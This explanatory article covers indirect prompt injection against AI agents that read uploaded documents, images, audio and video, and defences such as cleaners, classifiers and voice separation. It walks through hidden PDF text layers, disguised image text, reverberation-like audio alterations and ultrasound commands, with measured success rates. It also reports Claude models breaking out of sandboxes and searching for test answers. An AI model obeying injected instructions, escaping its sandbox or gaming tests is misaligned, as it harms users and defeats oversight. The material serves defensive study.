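# Safeguards for AI agents that read users' video, audio and documents

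## What happens when an AI agent reads a video, a recording or a document?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. Besides returning text like a chatbot, it can run code, open files, search the web or send email from its user's account. People now routinely give agents their own material to work on, such as meeting recordings, scanned letters and contracts. The agent then reads things that other people made while it is able to act for its user. Safeguards for this situation include isolated workspaces, limits on outgoing traffic, permissions, user approval of actions, evidence of where a file came from, and the consent of the people in it.

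In the example used throughout, a user gives an agent a 40-minute recording of a video call and a supplier's contract in PDF form, and asks it to email minutes of the call to the team. Even this routine request requires access to both files, the team's addresses and the user's mailbox, and nobody can undo sending the email.

### How a model comes to send an email

The model can only produce a tool call, which is a request for software to carry out an action or fetch data. It cannot send anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the process. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as an email's recipient, subject and text. The application runs the tool and sends back the result with the whole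 conversation so far, and the model either requests another tool or finishes. Some tools, such as web search, run instead on the servers of the provider, the company that runs the model.

A model's context is all the input it uses to decide what to do next, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the converted files and the results of earlier tool calls. Providers measure context in tokens, the small units of text, image or sound that a model processes, and each model has a maximum number of tokens its context can hold.

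Other software performs every action for the agent, so that software can also block an action. Code that the agent writes often runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Sandboxes vary a good deal in strength. Sending the email requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. If the credential is inside the sandbox, the agent's code can read it and pass it on.

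### The path of the two files

First, the file is uploaded and stored. Developers send files to Google's Gemini models, for example, through Google's *Files API*, which deletes each upload after 48 hours unless the developer deletes it sooner. Ordinary software then decodes the file, unpacking compressed video into pictures and sound, or a PDF into pages. That software is open to the same attacks as any program that opens files from strangers.

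Software converts a file before the model reads it, so the model never gets it in the form the user sees. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the model receives each page of a PDF as both an image and extracted text. The text alone takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, or 30,000 to 60,000 for a 20-page contract. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for PDFs, but OpenAI's software extracts only the text from Word documents and slide decks, so the model never sees a chart pasted into one. For a spreadsheet, the software takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. If a user attaches a supplier's price list as a single sheet of 4,000 rows, the model may give a confident answer based on only a quarter of the list.

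Video loses far more information. By default, Gemini receives one frame a second, plus the audio track and a timestamp for every second, according to Google's documentation. The call becomes 2,400 still pictures, whereas a recording at 30 frames a second would hold 72,000. The model can miss a slide that is on screen for only half a second, because the slide can fall between two sampled frames. At about 100 tokens per second of video, the call takes up about 240,000 tokens. High resolution, which helps the model read small print on a shared slide, triples that to about 720,000.

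Since September 2026, some Gemini models can also choose which stretches of a video to inspect, at what speed, and whether through frames, sound or transcript (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). Google recommends this mode for long videos, where it uses up to 88% fewer tokens. It makes checking harder, because the model may load frames that no filter has examined or skip the part of the call that mattered. Under the older method, a filter could examine the exact frames that the model was about to get.

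The older way to handle sound is to have a speech recogniser transcribe the recording and the language model read the transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is slow and loses acoustic information, and that recent models take in audio directly. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agents that listen, describes two ways they do this. Some models turn sound into discrete tokens that sit in the same sequence as words, while others pass continuous features through an adapter that fits them to the language model.

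Google counts 32 tokens for each second of audio, or 76,800 for the call. It also merges all channels into one, so a recording with each speaker on a separate channel loses that separation. The model writes a transcript, or labels such as "Speaker 1", only if the prompt asks for them. On the older route, a reviewer can check the agent's work against the transcript that the model received, but a transcript that the model writes afterwards is model output and may leave out the passage that steered the agent.

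Some or all of the converted material then enters the context. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the business version of ChatGPT puts the first 110,000 tokens of a single long document into the context. It puts the rest only in a search index, from which it retrieves passages that match the question. The supplier's 20 pages would fit, but if the contract were a framework agreement of several hundred pages, the minutes could cite it even though the model had received only the opening part and a few fragments.

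From here on the agent works through tool calls. It looks up the team's addresses and perhaps opens last month's minutes to copy their layout. Every result adds text to the context, some of it written by outsiders. Much of this text arrives through connectors, which let an agent use an outside service such as email or cloud storage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account by the company's engineers, warns against assuming that content is safe because it comes through a vetted connector, since a sound connector can still fetch a poisoned document.

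Some data remains after the email goes out. When the Claude website runs code for a user, the files in that workspace last for one session. Other data lasts longer, including the agent's memory, folders the user has shared with it, and the working notes of agents that run on a schedule. If the user later deletes the contract and the recording, any sentence the agent copied from the contract into its memory remains, as do the minutes in eight inboxes.

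Different safeguards act at different points along this path:

| Step | Safeguards that act there |
|---|---|
| Upload and storage | Consent of the people in the recording; evidence of where the file came from and how it has changed; limits on who can open it |
| Decoding and conversion | A sandbox around the software that opens the file |
| Entry into the context | Filters that look for hidden instructions; labels that record the source of each piece of data |
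| The model's choice of its next step | Training to disregard instructions that arrive inside files |
| Tool calls | Sandbox; limited permissions; approval by the user |
| Output | Egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses and services a sandbox may contact; the user's approval of the email itself |
| Storage or deletion | Time limits on files and session data; checks on what the agent keeps in memory |

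### Reading an instruction and following it

Prompt injection is text, image or sound that gets a model to follow instructions its user did not intend. It is indirect when it arrives inside material that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and if the model complies, it has treated data as a command.

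Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database engine can never run the entry as a command. This works because the engine treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives the user's request, a clause of the contract and the words on a slide as tokens in one sequence, and predicts the next token from the sequence so far. Developers can put tags around the contract to mark it as data, and can train the model to give the user's words priority. David C thinks such measures impose a distinction that the technology itself doesn't make, and so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older term for a privileged program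 that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

This argument is based on how models work and includes no estimate of how often attacks succeed. Training can lower the success rate, but the argument rules out the kind of guarantee that database engineers have.

Meetings are particularly risky for an agent to process because people spend much of them telling each other what to do. If someone says "Can you send everyone the new prices by Friday?", the agent should write the request down, but an agent with an email tool could act on it, even with no attacker involved. Contracts pose the same problem because they are full of instructions to the customer. Audio makes it even harder to separate the user's instructions from the material being analysed because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a voice assistant may receive both in the same input. Wang and colleagues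 add that an agent can hear a sentence correctly without knowing who said it, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, or whether that person had any authority over it.

### Who causes harm and who bears it

Anthropic groups the risks by source. A user may tell the agent to do something harmful, either out of malice or without understanding the command. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers do not expect better models to remove this risk, because more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An outside attacker may also reach the agent through files, tools or the network.

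The categories overlap in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step had the agent collect the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address (exfiltration). Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Although the attacker wrote the prompt, the user supplied it, so the model treated it as the user's own instructions. Anthropic judged that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

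At least four parties have a stake in the example. The user wants the minutes and is responsible for whatever goes out under their name. The recorded people, whose faces and voices are in the file, did not choose the agent and mostly cannot see what it does. The provider must protect its servers and keep each customer's files away from other customers' agents. The team members who receive the email will act on it. These interests soon conflict. The user may want to keep the recording to search it next year, but someone who spoke carelessly in minute 31 would not want that.

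### What could go wrong with the minutes

- The user picks a mailing list that includes the supplier, and the agent sends the supplier the team's frank remarks about its prices.
- Nobody told the people on the call that an AI system would process their voices, or that a company they have no dealings with would store them.
- The agent credits a promise to the wrong speaker, or misses a figure that was on screen between two sampled frames. The team then orders the wrong quantity.
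- Someone on the call says "just cancel the old order", and the agent, which has access to the purchasing system, cancels it.
- The agent cannot find the team's addresses. To finish the job it searches mailboxes that have nothing to do with the task, or uses a credential that it came across in the workspace.
- The PDF contains instructions that the user cannot see, or an outsider has tampered with the recording before the user uploads it in good faith. The agent follows the instructions and sends the contract, along with whatever else is in the folder, to a stranger.
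- The recording is a fake, or someone has cut a sentence from it, and tidy minutes lend it an authority it does not deserve.
- A flaw in the sandbox lets code from this session reach another customer's files.
- The injected instruction ends up in the minutes themselves, and a colleague's agent reads the email.
- The agent stores that instruction in its memory, and loads it again next week for a different task, after the user has deleted both files.

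## How can a file carry instructions that its user does not see or hear?

A person who opens a PDF sees the displayed page, but an agent's software may also read the text stored behind it, which lets people search the document, copy from it or have it read aloud. The stored text doesn't have to match the page, so it can include instructions that the user doesn't see. Instructions can also be hidden in the code behind an email, in lettering too faint to see in a picture, or in changes to a recording that a listener takes for room echo.

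These gaps are hard to close because most of them come from useful features. The ability to read pale or crooked lettering helps a model read bad scans, and blind readers rely on the text stored in a PDF.

A hidden instruction works only if it survives the file's conversion, reaches the model's context, and the model then follows it. In most laboratory tests, researchers make sure the instruction reaches the model and measure whether the model follows it.

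### Documents

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two PDFs of an algebra quiz, and the two looked the same on the page. Each had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second PDF also had a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, which was in the file's stored text but not visible on the page. Howard gave each file to two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

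With the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved only the problems on the page. With the altered one, both also correctly solved the sixth problem (t is 3 or 8). Both noticed that something was odd. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes aimed at AI systems as content and not as instructions, then solved the problem anyway.

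Neither assistant responded to the other bait in the stored text. One line instructed an AI solver to identify its provider and version, another requested a cryptographic signature, and a third was meant to get a phrase from *The Shining* into the answers. Howard had also swapped the order of two visible questions in the stored text, but both assistants followed the printed order.

The other requests were probably ignored because they had nothing to do with an algebra quiz, whereas the sixth problem looked like part of the same task. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag a quadratic equation. Suppose the supplier's contract had an invisible line setting the payment term at ten days. The agent could record that term in the minutes as part of the contract, and a colleague who opened the PDF to check would not find it.

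Howard recorded one run per assistant for each version, four answer sheets in all, and did not control how either assistant's software processed the PDF. The test therefore shows that the behaviour occurs but gives no failure rate. Claude could detect the mismatch if it received both the page images and the text, as Anthropic describes. A Word document sent through OpenAI's text-only route should be riskier, because the model cannot check whether a line was visible.

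### Images

Models that accept images can read the words in them, which makes them useful for screenshots and scanned letters. In July 2026 the AI security company DeepKeep announced an attack that exploits this ability and named it InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes how the attacker puts a picture in a public repository, a shared store of program code, and never has to contact the victim. When a developer asks a model to build something from that repository, the model processes the picture along with the rest. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also built a member login system with administrator credentials for the attacker, and gave the developer no sign that it had done so.

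DeepKeep hid its text either by making it almost the same colour as the background or by distorting it. Distortion helps against filters that use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn pictures of letters into text, which a second program can search for suspicious commands. In *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian account of DeepKeep's own report, Antipov (2026) explains that OCR looks for characters in expected patterns, so a warped line comes out as garbage or nothing. The AI model interprets the picture more broadly and can still make out the sentence.

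DeepKeep tested four models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2). According to Antipov, all four followed the hidden instructions in both versions of the attack, although they would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. Davison reports that success rates varied between the models, but neither source gives the rates or the number of attempts, so a model that complied once in fifty tries could count the same as one that complied every time. DeepKeep disclosed the problem to both developers. It sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

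All four models now have successors. Anthropic recommended Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge tasks in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), and OpenAI released its newest models the same month (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Users cannot tell from DeepKeep's July results how the newer models would behave.

A Cisco study with proper measurements seems to contradict DeepKeep. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, once as typed text and once as a picture of the text. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, and counted any reply with usable harmful detail as a success. The rate for GPT-4o was 35.6% with typed requests but only 7.7% with pictured ones, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 46.6% and 16.4%. Pictures worked nearly as well as text on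 Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen model from Alibaba. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 have since been replaced too.

Both findings can be true. The text in the Cisco pictures was visible and the requests were openly harmful, so a model could recognise them from their subject alone. InkJect used a request for a login system, which developers make every day. In the Cisco study, rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate against three of the four models, and heavy blur cut the rate against Claude to 0.7%. An attacker who warps a sentence until OCR cannot read it will therefore probably fail more often against the model as well.

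This research has usually targeted coding assistants. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reports on another case from July, in which a harmless-looking image could lead such assistants to expose sensitive data.

An image can even carry an instruction without containing any words. *Securing Agentic AI* describes how NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, showed a model a sequence of pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe. The model read the sequence as a puzzle and wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". Other sequences produced commands to read or delete a file. This is possible because newer models convert images and text into the same kind of internal representation and reason over both, and because developers train them to be good at puzzles. OCR can't detect these instructions because the pictures contain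 no text. NVIDIA demonstrates the attacks but doesn't report how often they succeed, and the models it discusses, including Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, are now old.

### Audio

An attacker can alter an audio recording without adding any words. Small changes to the sound alter how likely the model is to give each reply. An attacker who knows the model's internal values can run a computer search for changes that make a chosen reply very likely. The search penalizes larger changes to keep the recording close to the original.

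Chen and colleagues altered recordings to carry hidden instructions to 13 audio models whose internals are public. They made the changes resemble natural reverberation, so that a listener would hear a slightly echoing room. The attacker in their study can alter only the recording, and neither sees nor controls what the user asks about it. The researchers therefore prepared each altered recording with one set of user requests and tested it with 100 others.

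The researchers used altered audio to try to make all 13 models claim that they could not hear the audio, refuse the request, give false information, pass on a malicious link or take on a false identity. Across 13,000 trials, average success rates for these five kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 84% to 94%. Three of the models could also use tools, and the altered audio got them to run a web search, download a file, or read the user's calendar and email its contents to someone else, with average success rates between 79% and 96%.

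Two models were exceptions to these averages. SpeechGPT followed the hidden instructions in only 15% to 42% of trials. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 sound tokens, which leaves an attacker fewer fine adjustments to make. Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, completed the calendar theft in only 59% of trials because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

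Attackers do not have access to the internals of the best-known commercial models. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by sending recordings prepared on public models to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. Two of the agents were closely related to the public models, and the attacks on them succeeded 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. The third shared only its audio components with the model used to prepare the attack, and success fell to between 14% and 65%. Unauthorised tool calls worked in 41% to 65% of attempts across the three. These figures overstate how well the attack works, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already succeeded on the public models. They are still high enough to worry a company that builds a product on a public model or a close relative of one.

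Chen and colleagues' attack worked less often in a longer recording when the length of the altered section stayed the same. With 15 seconds altered, it succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. They tested this on only one small model, with the single aim of making it claim to hear nothing, and their hardware could not handle anything longer than ten minutes. It is unknown whether the attack would work on a user's 40-minute call, though someone who can edit the whole file could alter far more than 30 seconds.

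The evidence that listeners would not notice the changes comes mainly from acoustic measurements. The altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived speech quality that runs to about 4.5. Speech altered with older methods scored 1.18 and 2.23. A score of 3.16 suggests speech that sounds acceptable but not perfect, which is as good as many people would expect from a video call.

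An attacker who knows nothing about the model can instead play sounds near the microphone. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied commands that overlap with the user's speech to an agent. They generated 2,160 attack recordings with ten methods. Some commands used frequencies too high for people to hear, some sounded like background noise, and others were audible but hard to follow, for example because they were very fast or in a foreign language.

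The 11 agents tested followed the injected command in 49.37% of cases on average. The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 69.10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 26.95%. The rate varied even more by how the command was delivered than by model. Averaged over all the agents, commands carried on ultrasound succeeded in 81.55% of cases and whispered ones in 5.77%.

The tools in this test were simulated, and another model, Qwen-Max, judged from each agent's replies and tool calls whether it had followed the attacker. Liu and colleagues warn that these replies and tool calls do not prove that a real product would carry out the same action. They also tried some attacks with real loudspeakers and on a commercial phone with a built-in agent. The attacks could still work, but the inaudible ones weakened noticeably with distance. Liu and colleagues propose a defence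 that separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same person.

Google has since released Gemini 4, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated its Carbon and Argon versions in October 2026. The GPT-4o audio model and the three Gemini 2.5 models in the study are older than Gemini 3 Pro. A newer model is not necessarily safer against this attack. Without any interference, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the users' requests correctly and Flash-Lite only 42%, so Flash-Lite may have ignored many hidden commands because it follows spoken commands badly. Liu and colleagues suspect that better hearing makes a model more exposed, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a counterexample in their own table. It completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but followed only 45.10% of the injected ones.

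Many of the models that Chen and colleagues attacked, including Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, are also several generations old. But anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights can keep running it in a product after a successor comes out.

The study by Chen and colleagues is the closer of the two to the case of an uploaded recording. The overlapping sounds would matter if a participant played them during the meeting. Chen and colleagues also consider that possibility, since an AI notetaker receives audio from every participant, including a malicious one.

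### Video

A video combines pictures with a soundtrack, so in principle it can carry everything described above. There is little direct evidence that outsiders can steer an agent through video. *Multimodal prompt injection*, an article on attacks through images, sound and video, quotes guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. The guidance lists video as a possible carrier of hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues also list online videos as one way altered sound could reach a model, but their experiments used audio files.

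Much of the research on attacks through video concerns jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 2,920 short videos and tested them on eight models. Each video showed up to four scenes related to a harmful request, and half of the videos also showed the request as text in the picture.

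More scenes generally made the models more likely to comply. When the request was typed separately, the attack's success rate against one Qwen model rose from 50.75% with one scene to 68.70% with four. For seven of the eight models, putting the request in the video worked better than typing it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the exception, LLaVA-Video, is worse at reading text in pictures.

This shows that a model can read an instruction in video frames and act on it, as an outsider's attack would require, but not how often such an attack would succeed. In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to follow the instruction, whereas an outsider's instruction would have to divert the model from the user's request for meeting minutes. The videos were only eight seconds long, and the models received four frames per second. At Gemini's default of one frame per second, the model may never receive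 text that appears only briefly. But a 40-minute call yields 2,400 frames at that rate, and few users will check them all for small print.

### What people have found in real use

Most hidden instructions found outside laboratories are much simpler and consist of text. On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails with one message for the recipient and another for the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. The visible part offered a password-protected attachment and supplied the password. The hidden part could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox, which might lead a recipient who had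 ignored the email to open it.

Barracuda gave other examples from real use. An invoice email contained a hidden block telling the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. A CV contained hidden text telling a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10, much like the case David C describes. Walsh (2026) reports in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that a US court filing also contained white text on a white background. Website owners used the same trick 25 years ago to influence search engines.

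The invoice email can work even if the assistant can only write summaries and has no way to move money, because the employee makes the payment, persuaded by what looks like the assistant's own advice. Limits on an agent's tools would therefore do little against this kind of fraud. Apollo Raines, who develops an AI code-review tool, told Arntz (*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, 2026) that people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". The same trick would work with the supplier's contract, because colleagues tend to act on minutes without checking the documents behind them.

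The laboratory studies and the reports from real use also measure different things. Liu and colleagues recorded how many attacks they attempted and how many worked. Barracuda found emails in circulation but did not report how widespread the campaign was or how often it succeeded. Many of the hidden instructions may have achieved nothing. Arntz points out that whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the email. The sender usually cannot know which assistant the recipient uses, if any. Researchers choose the model and supply the tools, so their success rates describe what happens after hidden instructions reach a model.

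Most reported cases involve hidden text, maybe because text is the easiest thing to hide. It is also the easiest to find, since a security company can search the code of millions of emails for invisible characters. An altered recording contains no comparable sign to search for, so the small number of reported cases involving recordings is weak evidence that nobody is trying this.

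## How well do filters and training stop hidden instructions?

Developers try to stop hidden instructions by cleaning the uploaded file, having a second program check the converted material, or training the model to disregard instructions it finds in files. For agents that listen to live speech, Liu and colleagues also test whose voice gave the command. All of these methods reduce the number of successful attacks, but none has reliably stopped them all.

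### Cleaning the file

The stored text of Howard's altered algebra quiz included a problem that did not appear on the page. Software can look for this kind of mismatch by converting each page to an image, running OCR on it, and comparing the result with the stored text. Anything found only in the stored text is suspect, and the software can delete it or warn the user. This check would find an invisible ten-day payment term in the supplier's contract. A cruder version discards the stored text and gives the model only the page images.

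Because OCR makes mistakes, a strict comparison flags many legitimate scans, while a loose one may miss a changed digit. Neither method removes a visible instruction in small print that nobody reads.

A picture or recording has no stored text to compare. Software can instead re-encode it, for example by shrinking the picture or compressing the sound, to try to destroy the fine changes that carry the instruction. Heavy blur had this effect on pictured requests in the Cisco study, but it also removes small print that the user wanted the agent to read. An attacker who can guess which conversion a product uses can test altered recordings against it and keep only the changes that survive.

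*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) combines several checks. Its text cleaner splits the input into short pieces, scores each piece for signs that it is meant to override the agent's instructions, and rewrites or removes the highest-scoring pieces. Its image cleaner runs OCR, reads the image's metadata, and uses an image model to look for patches with unusual features. It blurs only the patches it rates least trustworthy.

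Both cleaners record where each piece of input came from and how far to trust it. The software checks this record again just before the main model runs and after it answers. If low-trust material contributed heavily to the answer, the model must produce a new one with that material suppressed further.

The system described by Syed and colleagues detected 94% of the injections in its test, compared with 52% for a keyword filter, 61% for a check of only the model's output, and 66% for a model with extra safety training. Syed and colleagues list "provable" safety among the system's properties because all text and images pass through a cleaner first. But the cleaners rely on trained models that can be wrong, and 6% of the attacks got past them. The prototype's main models, GPT-4o-mini or the open models LLaVA and BLIP-2, are several generations old.

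### Checking material before the model reads it

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, in this case suspicious and harmless. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, through intermediary programs that can hold back a result while a classifier examines it. The classifier can be small and fast because it does not have to do the user's task. Anthropic accepts the delay it adds because a later check would reveal little. Once a poisoned document has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

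The check has to cover every form in which material reaches the model. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe an organisation that filters text but not pictures. An attacker uploads a photograph of a forbidden request with a message asking for help with "the assignment in this photo". The filter checks only the message, which is harmless, and the model then reads the request in the photograph. The 40-minute call could have the same gap if the classifier reads a transcript but the agent's model processes the audio directly. A change to the audio that manipulates the model may leave no trace in a transcript made by another program.

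A classifier also has trouble with instructions that look normal, such as Howard's extra algebra problem or the emailed prompt in Anthropic's exercise with the stolen cloud credentials.

Making the classifier more sensitive produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. Suppose one file in 10,000 carries a hidden instruction, and a classifier catches 94% of those files but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million files, it would catch 94 of the 100 that carry hidden instructions and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so most people would soon stop reading them.

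Anthropic describes another arrangement, in which a subordinate agent reads the untrusted file and passes only structured facts, such as dates and prices, to the main agent, which never receives the raw text. This becomes dangerous if developers let the main agent trust these facts more than it would trust the file, because they came from inside the system. A false payment term in the file would then be treated as more credible after the subordinate agent extracted it.

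### Training the model to ignore what it reads

To train a model against injection, developers build examples in which a document or search result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. They reward the model for finishing the user's task and penalise it for obeying the conflicting instruction. Developers usually also teach the model a ranking of sources, called an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, then text from files and tools.

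Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that no amount of such training can produce a guarantee. Like David C, they start from the single sequence of tokens that the model receives, and they add three steps:

1. The markers that show who is speaking are tokens too, and an attacker can imitate them.
2. The model therefore has to infer from the content which parts are commands, and the attacker controls some of that content.
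3. So some content must exist that the model will, with a probability above zero, treat as a command. The same holds for any trained filter that reads the same sequence.

The first step of the argument is open to objection, because providers can reserve the real markers so that nothing in a file ever converts into them. This stops exact copies, although a model may still respond to a good imitation. The conclusion is also only that the chance of a successful attack is above zero, which would be true even if it were one in a trillion. Bhattarai and Vu do not claim that every system will be broken into, so tests still have to show how low the rate can go. They propose enforcing rules outside the model.

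They also give a more practical reason why training falls short. Safety training teaches models to refuse plainly malicious requests, but an attacker can make an instruction look like an internal note or a routine step. Whether the agent should obey depends on facts that may not be in the text. For example, "Send the signed copy to our legal team" could be a normal line in the supplier's contract or an attacker's attempt to steal the document.

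### Separating the user's voice from other voices

An outsider's spoken command usually comes in a different voice from the user's, which is a clue that text lacks. Liu and colleagues used this clue to build a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It is meant to protect someone who is talking to an agent while another person or a hidden loudspeaker issues a command nearby. It does not need an earlier sample of the user's voice.

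CADV first splits the sound into two tracks, one with the dominant voice, which it assumes is the user's, and one with everything else. If the second track is very quiet compared with the first, CADV ignores it. Otherwise, another model turns each track into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker, and CADV compares the two lists. How similar they must be to count as the same speaker depends on the relative loudness of the tracks, because faint speech gives less reliable numbers. A speech recogniser then transcribes the second track, and CADV discards laughter, interjections and fragments too short to be a command. It blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words.

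The defence detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on how the attacker delivered the command. Averaged over the ten delivery methods, the attack success rate fell from about 49% to 14%. For one inaudible high-frequency method, it fell from 70.55% to 2.32%. Commands carried on ultrasound still succeeded in 33.95% of cases, down from 81.55%, and foreign-language commands in 29%. On one of the agents, Liu and colleagues also tried two defences that only add text to the prompt. These helped less because the model has already processed the mixed voices by the time they take effect.

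CADV's false alarm rate depends on the setting. Liu and colleagues tested 200 harmless commands against recorded background noise from each setting. CADV wrongly blocked none in a public station and three in a park, but 28 in a cafeteria and 70 in a small office meeting where several people were talking. A user who gave the agent 20 commands during such a meeting could expect about seven to be wrongly blocked. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in these cases, but acknowledge that this has a real drawback.

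CADV would do little against instructions hidden in the uploaded recording of a call, because the user isn't speaking to the agent in it and every voice belongs on the call, including those that tell someone to do something. Chen and colleagues' reverberation-like changes to recordings also add no second speaker for CADV to detect. Even in live use, an attacker who replays or clones the user's voice removes the difference that CADV measures. Liu and colleagues leave tests of such attackers to future work.

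### What a 0.1% success rate means

Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security testing company Gray Swan. When the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them, the rate rose to between 5% and 6%.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, and one likely reason is rounding. A true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1%, but it gives 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

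The second reason is that some test cases are harder to attack than others. If 92 of every 100 cases resist every attack and each attempt on the other eight has a 1.25% chance of success, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each case, the attacker has probably broken into most of the eight weak cases and none of the rest, for a total of 5.7%. Further attempts would add little. Adaptation can instead push the total above 9.5%, because an attacker who learns from failures makes better attempts later.

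The single-attempt rate is misleading because the attacker decides how often to try. Anyone can open an account with a public product, test 100 versions of a contract containing hidden instructions, and send the victim only the version that worked. That version is more likely than an untested one to work on the victim's agent, although the test is imperfect because the attacker does not know what the victim will ask or which other files will be present. Attackers can also target many agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, a message that reaches 100,000 such agents would succeed about 100 times.

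Several newer models have followed Opus 4.7. In June, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the testing report published with the models, and gave figures for attacks on coding agents. An earlier card, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, covers computer use, in which the agent works from screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard.

| Model | What the test covered | Attack success rate |
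|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, with all safeguards on | 8% on the first attempt, 50% with unlimited attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's benchmark for agents | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and they show a fivefold improvement. Whether 0.41% is a good result depends on what the testers counted. It is very low if it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded. But if it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

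Later cards describe further progress. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more resistant to injection than Sonnet 4.6. It reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, although the model scored between two older models on safety tests for coding and computer use. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Users of the current version would do better to check its own results. The card for Claude 5.2 has a section on injection in agents, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

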